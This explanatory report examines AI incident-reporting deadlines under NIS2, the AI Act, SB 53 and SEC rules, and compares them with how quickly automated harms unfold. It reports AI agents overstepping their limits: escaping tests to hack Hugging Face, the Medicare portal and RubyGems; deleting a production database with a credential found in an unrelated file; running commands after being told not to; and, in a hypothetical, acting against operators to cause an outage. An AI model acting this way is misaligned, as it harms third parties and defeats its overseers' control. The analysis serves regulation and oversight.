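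The SEC bans unreasonable delay in making the decision, and its 2023 release gives examples. One is a board committee deliberately postponing its meeting on the question past the time it normally needs to convene. Another is a company changing its procedures to give itself longer to assess an incident already under way. The release sets no maximum number of days, and a company that follows its usual procedures can cite them as evidence of good faith.

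American health-privacy rules treat a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day it knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. NIS2, Article 73 and SB 53 have no such express rule, so a company that reviews its logs carefully takes on reporting duties that a careless competitor avoids. The EU's Code of Practice partly corrects this by obliging signatories to look for incidents in outside sources too.

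### One outage, six due dates

Suppose a frontier developer listed in the United States also runs a cloud service in the EU and sells a tool, built on its own model, that ranks emergency calls. Assume the laws stay as they are in December 2026 and no exception for overlapping duties applies. At 9:00 on Wednesday 1 March 2028, the model acts against its operators' instructions and takes down the whole cloud service and the emergency tool for two hours. An ambulance arrives late, and the caller suffers a serious injury.

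The company works out what happened in stages:

- **Wednesday 1 March, 10:00:** Staff confirm that the cloud service has been down for more than 30 minutes, which makes the incident significant under NIS2. They blame a hardware fault.
- **Monday 6 March:** The ambulance service tells the company about the injured caller. The Commission's draft guidance lists temporary downtime among its examples of AI incidents, so the company now knows of a serious incident even though it still has the wrong explanation for the outage.
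- **Friday 10 March, 16:00:** An engineer finds log entries that give good reason to believe the model acted against its instructions.
- **Tuesday 14 March:** A full review confirms it.
- **Monday 20 March:** Two large customers have left, and the company decides that the incident is material.

| Report | Starting event | Due | Days after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Awareness, 1 March, 10:00 | Thursday 2 March, 10:00 | 1 |
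| NIS2 incident notification | Awareness, 1 March, 10:00 | Saturday 4 March, 10:00 | 3 |
| Illinois | Reasonable belief, 10 March, 16:00 | Monday 13 March, 16:00 | 12 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness, 6 March | Tuesday 21 March at the latest | 20 |
| SEC, Form 8-K | Finding of materiality, 20 March | Friday 24 March | 23 |
| SB 53 (California) | Discovery, 14 March | Wednesday 29 March | 28 |

Regulators could challenge the dates for Article 73 and the SEC. On 6 March the company had reason to think that the downtime had contributed to the injury, so an authority could insist that "immediately" meant that week. The SEC could ask whether 19 days was unreasonably long to decide whether the incident was material.

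The company also had eight more days to report because its investigation was slow. If its engineers had read the logs on the day of the outage, the company would have discovered the critical safety incident on 6 March, when it learned of the injury, and the Californian report would have been due on 21 March instead of 29 March.

If the model had behaved in the same way but the ambulance had arrived in time and nobody had been hurt, the company would probably not have had to report under Article 73 or to Illinois or California. It would still have had to submit its NIS2 reports and perhaps the SEC filing.

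### The Medicare breach

The email to Services Australia in September 2026 concerned a breach almost three months old. Information Age dates the breach to between about 4:00 and 5:00 on Friday 19 June, Australian eastern time. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending when it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

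OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days later. The government then made it public, Coker (2026) reported on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

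The breach therefore went unrecorded at OpenAI for up to 54 days, and the company then took at least 29 more to tell the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). OpenAI has since apologised. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Short first notices, such as NIS2's early warning, are meant to prevent this kind of delay.

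A 24-hour reporting limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 13 August, a 72-hour limit on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. Even the 24-hour limit would have cut only 28 of the 83 days between breach and notice. Most of the other 55 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and a deadline that starts with awareness cannot shorten that period.

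### Anthropic's tests and other late discoveries

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old test records. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* says that the company began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It dates the earliest incident to April, but it is an anonymous repost and so weak evidence for exact dates. Anthropic published its first findings on 30 July, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

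If the repost is right, the earliest incident went unnoticed for at least about 12 weeks, and Anthropic then published within a week of starting to look. Anthropic published much faster than OpenAI, which took 29 days, but the period before discovery was similarly long. Anthropic would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline, had it applied, with time to spare, even for an incident from April.

In other cases outsiders made the incident public before the developer did. OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The registry stopped accepting new sign-ups for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Independent security researchers publicly linked the activity to OpenAI's agents four months later, on 11 September. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used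 the site but described their tasks as harmless, and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. RubyGems knew in May that something was wrong, but a victim's knowledge doesn't start the developer's time limit.

Google took almost two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta note that Google disclosed this only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

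### Does a break-in count if nobody is hurt?

SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report any of these break-ins. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. In the Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent read some internal files and settings and created a small test file.

Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its own developer, requires no actual harm. Its exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, so a model that deceived its developer during a test of hacking skills could still trigger a report. But breaking into another organisation's computer does not in itself deceive the developer, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

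Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the Californian standard, and point out that New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition. The shorter 72-hour limit in those states will therefore make no difference to break-ins like these. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

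Federal law doesn't fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to reveal alarming behaviour it finds in testing, unless the behaviour exposes data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules. Both bills in Congress would cover at least some break-ins that injure nobody.

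Under EU law the answer is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is based on the resulting harm and does not mention hacking or unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta say that even the Hugging Face intrusion arguably falls outside this definition. Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI did have to report that intrusion, but they warn that future incidents may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models and the Code of Practice both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding and the Code is voluntary.

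The draft guidance on Article 73 suggests how severe harm might have to be to count as serious, although it covers only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Under the guidance, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale. If the Medicare portal had been in Europe, reading some of its files would hardly have met either test.

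OpenAI appears to read the definition narrowly. It reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but filed no report on RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). It also didn't report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how grave an incident must be, but Soares (2026) says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident. A developer that reads the definition narrowly can conclude that it never had a deadline, and the authority may then learn of the event only from the press.

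### Does the AI Act cover tests?

An event can also fall outside the AI Act because of its setting. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but testing in real-world conditions remains subject to the Act. That phrase normally refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory. Some of the 2026 tests touched real systems, though they were not meant to.

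Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exclusion applies. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to regard an agent as put into service because it escaped during development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of release, and that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing.

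The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its large training run until its retirement. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, also relayed by Bot Mutiny, in which the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

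Andrš (2026) argues on different grounds in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover a model even if its developer only uses it in-house. This matters because, as she notes, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report. If using a model for a company's own work counts as putting it into service, the research exclusion would no longer protect it.

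The Commission's argument fits the Act's purpose better than Scannell's, since the victim of a break-in suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. But Scannell's argument is closer to the Act's wording, which matters in a case about fines. The official's version also complicates deadlines, because if the Act becomes enforceable only when a model escapes, a developer that has not noticed the escape will believe it is still running an exempt test.

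The dispute may soon reach a formal stage. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Commission officials said they were already in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating the incidents. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the Commission's first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

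Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A case on that basis would not depend on whether the break-ins were serious incidents or were reported late, but the Commission would still have to show that the research exclusion did not apply.

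## How fast do automated harms unfold?

In five well-documented cases, automated systems caused damage over periods from nine seconds to four and a half days. The fastest harms end long before a 24-hour report is due. Some slower ones, such as intrusions that nobody notices for weeks, can still be going on when the report arrives.

How much a delay in stopping costs depends on how the harm grows. Three shapes are common:

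- A single irreversible act does all its direct damage at once. Halting the system a minute later saves nothing, unless it was about to do something else.
- Steady accumulation adds harm at a roughly constant rate, so the total is the rate multiplied by the time. A company that halves its stopping time halves the harm.
- Exponential spread happens when each affected machine goes on to affect others. If the number doubles every *d* seconds, one machine becomes 2^(t/d) machines after *t* seconds. Each further doubling adds as much harm as the whole incident had caused up to then.

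The table shows how long each of the five cases took, counted from the first harmful action. Most fell outside the reporting laws or happened before those laws existed.

| Case | Shape | Time to detection | Time to stop | Time to full damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database, 2026 | Single irreversible act | Under 10 minutes | 9 seconds (the act ended by itself) | 9 seconds, but the data stayed missing for about 3 days |
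| Slammer worm, 2003 | Exponential spread | No exact time known | Many sites blocked it within an hour | About 10 minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Steady accumulation | Almost none | About 45 minutes | About 45 minutes for the trades, longer for the final loss |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Steady accumulation | Not published | 78 minutes | Almost 11 days until about 99% of machines were back |
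| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Accumulation with a late peak | About 2 to 4 days | About 4.5 days | About 4.5 days |

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before release. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Crane.

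Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, because Railway's system did not ask for confirmation and there was no further step to block once the agent had sent its command. Crane is the only source for the nine-second figure. Railway confirms that the deletion ran immediately but doesn't say how long it took.

Within ten minutes, Crane had complained to Railway's chief executive on the social network X. The consequences appeared later, on Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect their rental cars. The rental firms had no record of who they were, because every reservation from the previous three months was missing. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the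 rest.

When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting roughly 30 hours for an answer, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a 30-hour outage, which the post doesn't quite support.

Crane announced on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that the data had been recovered (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but commands sent directly by software, like the agent's, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those commands.

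The act was therefore irreversible only because of how Railway had built that one route into its system. System design also contributed to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, but no later design change could undo that harm. For PocketOS, a report due 24 hours after the deletion would have arrived on Saturday afternoon, long after the deletion had finished but while the rental firms were still struggling with its effects.

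Crane also lists earlier failures of the same coding tool. In December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. It deleted files and shut down running programs, and a member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug. Crane is an angry customer making a case against his suppliers, and he gives no timings for this incident. Still, the incident shows that the last part of stopping time, carrying out the decision, can fail if the only way to halt an agent is to tell it to stop.

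### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm.

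The fault began with an incomplete software update. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code reused a switch that had once turned on an older function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and on the eighth the switch still activated Power Peg.

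Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and sent them to the market until it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. When the old function started running again, it could not detect that an order was complete, so it kept sending small orders.

Warnings arrived before any money was at risk. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

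Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts almost as soon as the market opened. They could not tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources, so technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

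By the time the orders stopped, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, although the real rate must have varied, particularly after the failed repair. At a constant rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

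In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Before it stopped the router, Knight spent most of its time diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in about a second at the average rate, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Yet the firm already used automatic stops for some of one trading group's strategies. These stops halt a system when a preset condition is met, without waiting for a human decision. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight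 had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

### The CrowdStrike update: withdrawn in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty file that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A bug in a program that checks such files before release had let the faulty one through.

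Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed in those 78 minutes, an average of over 100,000 a minute. Computers crashed as they received the file, and the crashes did not spread between machines. A computer that was switched off during the 78 minutes and came online later was safe.

Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Customers and partners worked around the clock and had many of these computers running again within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), the number of Windows machines running the company's software had returned to about 99% of its earlier level only by the evening of 29 July, New York time. That was almost 11 days after the release. A report sent 24 hours after the first crash would have arrived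 during the recovery, almost 23 hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

The case also shows that a company can limit harm without reacting faster. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but not the kind of file that failed. After the outage, it promised to send such files to a small test group before gradually extending them to everyone else. A gradual release is a form of rate limit, a cap on how much a system may do in a given time, and it would have reduced the number of computers that crashed in the same 78 minutes.

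### Slammer: doubling every 8.5 seconds

Slammer was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the outbreak from internet traffic records and found that the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

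The Slammer worm spread quickly because it fit into a single 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Earlier worms such as Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes in 2001, while Slammer infections initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

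At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 after one minute and almost 18,000 after two. An administrator who took two minutes to decide instead of one would have faced more than a hundred times as many infected machines. In practice, the growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's copies had filled so much of the network's capacity that they interfered with one another.

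Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 addresses infected by the Slammer worm in its first half hour. They treat this as a minimum, because errors in how the worm picked its targets caused their monitors to miss some infected machines. Slammer's traffic overloaded networks, put cash machines out of service, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, even though the worm carried no code meant to destroy anything.

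People reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites had blocked the type of traffic the worm used, which was easy to recognise and had few other important uses. The blocks relieved the overloaded networks but came too late to limit the number of infections. Moore and colleagues conclude that no human administrator could react in time to a worm this fast, and they call for automatic defences.

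Their conclusion applies to the response during an outbreak. Administrators who had installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw in the preceding months did not have to react at all. The conclusion also depends on the doubling time. At Code Red's rate, one infected machine would need about ten hours to become 75,000. That is long enough for people to notice and start blocking traffic, but less than half of a 24-hour reporting limit.

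### The Hugging Face intrusion: four and a half days

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026), a discussion forum post, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction. The two earliest entries below and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July come from *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

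- Late May: An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet when they are not allowed to.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents. Staff on call decide that the test does not need to stop.
- 8 July: The main part of the attack begins, according to OpenAI.
- 9 July, 02:28 UTC: The agents take the first action that Hugging Face could later reconstruct.
- 11 to 13 July: The attack reaches its peak.
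- 13 July, 14:14 UTC: The agents take the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion has affected its own data.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. On the same day, agents break into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.
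- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from an intrusion that spanned 107 hours and 46 minutes, an average of one every 22 seconds. The actions came at machine speed, but the intrusion lasted long enough for people to interrupt it.

The sources disagree about when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places detection "earlier this week", which points to about Monday 13 July, the day the recorded actions ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection around Saturday 11 July.

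The difference matters for a 24-hour limit that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. If Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on Saturday, an early warning would have been due on Sunday, while the intruders were still active. If it noticed on Monday, the warning would have been due after they had left. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

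OpenAI's systems caused the harm, but the company did not connect them to the intrusion until a week after it ended. A decision on 27 June to stop the test would have come 12 days before the first recorded action at Hugging Face.

### How quickly intruders move, and how long they stay

Security companies commonly measure the speed of ordinary criminal intrusions by breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. A company can often contain an intruder by cutting off a single machine before the breakout, but afterwards it has to search for others. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

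In one intrusion from the same study, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in (SecurityBrief US, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, 2026).

One criminal group can pass its access to another in as little as 22 seconds, according to the latest report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, cited in ComplexDiscovery's *Twenty-Two Seconds to Hand-Off* (2026). Defenders can therefore misjudge an alert that looks minor, because the intruder may already have handed access to a more dangerous one.

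CrowdStrike sells software meant to catch intruders before they spread, and Mandiant sells help to companies after a break-in, so both benefit commercially from alarming figures. Each company's figures come from the intrusions it observed, which may not be typical. The records of 27 and 22 seconds are extremes, and a defence based on them would be planned for the worst case. The 29-minute average is more useful, but individual times may vary widely around it.

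Many intrusions last far longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the intrusions the company investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers were hired under false identities. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups and notes that such intruders often hide in network-edge devices that keep few activity records.

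The fast and slow figures are compatible because they measure different things. An intruder can reach a second machine in half an hour and then read a company's email for four months. If the company discovers a spy after 122 days and needs three more to remove him, a 24-hour notice arrives on day 123, while he is still inside. At Knight Capital, the harm was over before a 24-hour notice would have been due.

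Some automated harms end quickly but go unreported for a long time. In the Medicare breach, there was no activity left to stop on the portal after the first hour, but the weakness OpenAI's agent had used to get in stayed open.

### Deadlines divided by harms

California's usual 15-day reporting limit is 480 times as long as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of trading, and a 24-hour limit is 32 times as long. Even China's one-hour limit for operators of critical systems, the shortest of the reporting periods described earlier, is 15 minutes longer than Knight's trading, though it is shorter than the 78 minutes for which CrowdStrike's update was live.

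The ratios understate the delay because they leave out the time before the company becomes aware of the incident, which is when the time limit starts. They also weight every minute equally, although in an exponential spread most of the damage occurs in the last few minutes before a halt. A ratio below 1 means that the harm lasted longer than the time limit. A report could then arrive before the harm ended if someone noticed the incident early enough.

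| Period measured | Length | 24 hours (NIS2 early warning) | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 15 days (AI Act, California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: deletion of the database | 9 seconds | 9,600 to 1 | 28,800 to 1 | 144,000 to 1 |
| Fastest breakout in 2025 | 27 seconds | 3,200 to 1 | 9,600 to 1 | 48,000 to 1 |
| Slammer: 90% of vulnerable machines infected | 10 minutes | 144 to 1 | 432 to 1 | 2,160 to 1 |
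| Average breakout in 2025 | 29 minutes | 50 to 1 | 149 to 1 | 745 to 1 |
| Knight Capital: unwanted trading | 45 minutes | 32 to 1 | 96 to 1 | 480 to 1 |
| CrowdStrike: faulty update live | 78 minutes | 18 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 277 to 1 |
| Hugging Face: first to last recorded action | 4.5 days | 0.22 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| CrowdStrike: release to 99% recovery | 10.8 days | 0.09 to 1 | 0.28 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
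| Median intrusion: time undetected | 14 days | 0.07 to 1 | 0.21 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Median espionage case: time undetected | 122 days | 0.008 to 1 | 0.02 to 1 | 0.12 to 1 |

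## What can a report achieve when the harm is already over?

A report due in 15 days cannot stop a harm that lasts 45 minutes. In 2009, the American law professor Fred Cate raised a similar objection to laws that require companies to notify people of data breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, a study of those laws by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, quotes him as saying that "if we think breaches really cause harm, then notices are too little". He added that if breaches do no harm, the notices are an unnecessary cost.

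A report filed after the harm is over can still warn other possible victims, help prevent a repeat, preserve evidence, inform investors and provide data for later rules. Some of these purposes need speed far more than others. A delay of a few hours can make a warning useless, but an annual table of incidents is just as good if each report took a month.

### Warning the next victim

A warning helps a company only if it arrives before that company is attacked. Suppose attackers use the same weakness to break into one company a day for 100 days. The first victim notices after three days and reports a day later. The authority alerts the other companies the next day, and they take two days to close the weakness. The attacks stop working after seven days, and about 93 companies escape. If the first victim takes 15 days to report instead of one, the attacks work for 21 days and about 79 companies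 escape. If the attackers hit all 100 companies in the first hour, as a fast worm could, neither report protects anyone.

AI is shortening the time in which a warning is useful. In a September 2026 paper on cyberattacks against financial firms, the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, describes frontier models as "collapsing the window from discovery to exploitation". A notice that once gave companies weeks to repair a flaw may now give them much less time.

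Even so, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to check its old test records and find break-ins by its own models. Those break-ins had ended, but Anthropic could now correct the way it ran its tests.

Anthropic could react because OpenAI's statement was public. A confidential report helps other companies only if the authority passes the warning on. NIS2 gives authorities that role. SB 53 does so less clearly, because the list of permitted recipients on Counsel Stack doesn't include other developers or possible victims.

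### Preventing a repeat

A report can also lead someone to fix the weakness behind an incident. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within 24 hours of documenting it, Services Australia would have had four more weeks to close a hole that other intruders could have used.

A public complaint can have the same effect. Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions after the founder of PocketOS wrote online about losing his database, and no reporting law was involved.

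American laws on personal data breaches provide two decades of evidence on whether notices reduce later harm. California passed the first, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

In the published version of their study, Romanosky and colleagues (2011) conclude that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, totaled for each state every six months, and accounted for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends, income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

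The estimate is fragile. An earlier manuscript put the reduction at 5.7%, close to this estimate, but iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reports that a 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect. The complaints don't show which thefts began with a breach, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the laws affected only those that did. The state laws also generally required "timely" notice, so the study compares a duty to notify with no duty at all and cannot show whether a 24-hour deadline works better than a 15-day one.

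*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) extended the comparison to all 50 states and about 20 years. It used synthetic control, a method that compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend before the law changed. The basic duty to notify the people affected reduced identity-theft reports by about 3 to 5%. A duty to tell a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. But reports rose by about 5% where states made companies disclose even breaches the companies had judged low-risk.

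That increase might mean that people who receive too many notices stop acting on them, as Cate warned. It could also mean that notices prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored, since Kesari counts reports, not thefts. Either way, a law that leads to more reports does not necessarily prevent more harm.

Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws improve companies' own security. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no later decrease in the misuse of stolen data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found significantly fewer breaches. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

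Both studies compare changes in places that adopted a law with changes in places that did not, and they depend on counting breaches. Romanosky and colleagues avoided such counts because companies can keep breaches secret until a law makes them report. A new law can therefore raise the number of known breaches even if the true number falls. This bias would tend to hide an improvement, so it is a bigger problem for Greenwood and Vaaler's result than for the reduction Kim and colleagues found.

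### Preserving evidence

Article 73 of the AI Act protects evidence by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before starting any investigation that could obscure the causes of an incident. A provider that wants to retrain a faulty model to see whether the fault disappears therefore has a reason to report before day 15. The requirement applies to investigations, so it should not prevent a provider from switching off a harmful system before reporting.

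Good records often matter more than a fast report. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Investigators who receive a report on day 15 still have most of that period left, but if nobody notices the harm for seven months, the logs may be gone. In July, Anthropic could find its earlier break-ins only because it still had the records of its tests.

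### Informing investors and customers

Public reports are also supposed to make companies more careful. If customers and investors punish a company for a breach, other companies have a reason to prevent one. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this idea on Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain. Criminals stole 56 million payment-card numbers from the chain over several months in 2014. Home Depot apparently did not know until the journalist Brian Krebs revealed the theft on 2 September.

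The study uses debit-card payments that one large bank processed for 302 stores over 20 weeks. It compares the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles to the 114 that did not. Angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was close, so a loss of trust should have hurt the stores near one more. Hydari and colleagues found no evidence of such a loss and suggest that disclosure laws may be ineffective.

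Their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The margin of error for sales runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The figures for store visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss a fall in customers that affected all Home Depot stores equally.

Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which companies lost 0.6% of their market value on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect did not last. For a company worth $10 billion, that loss would be $60 million.

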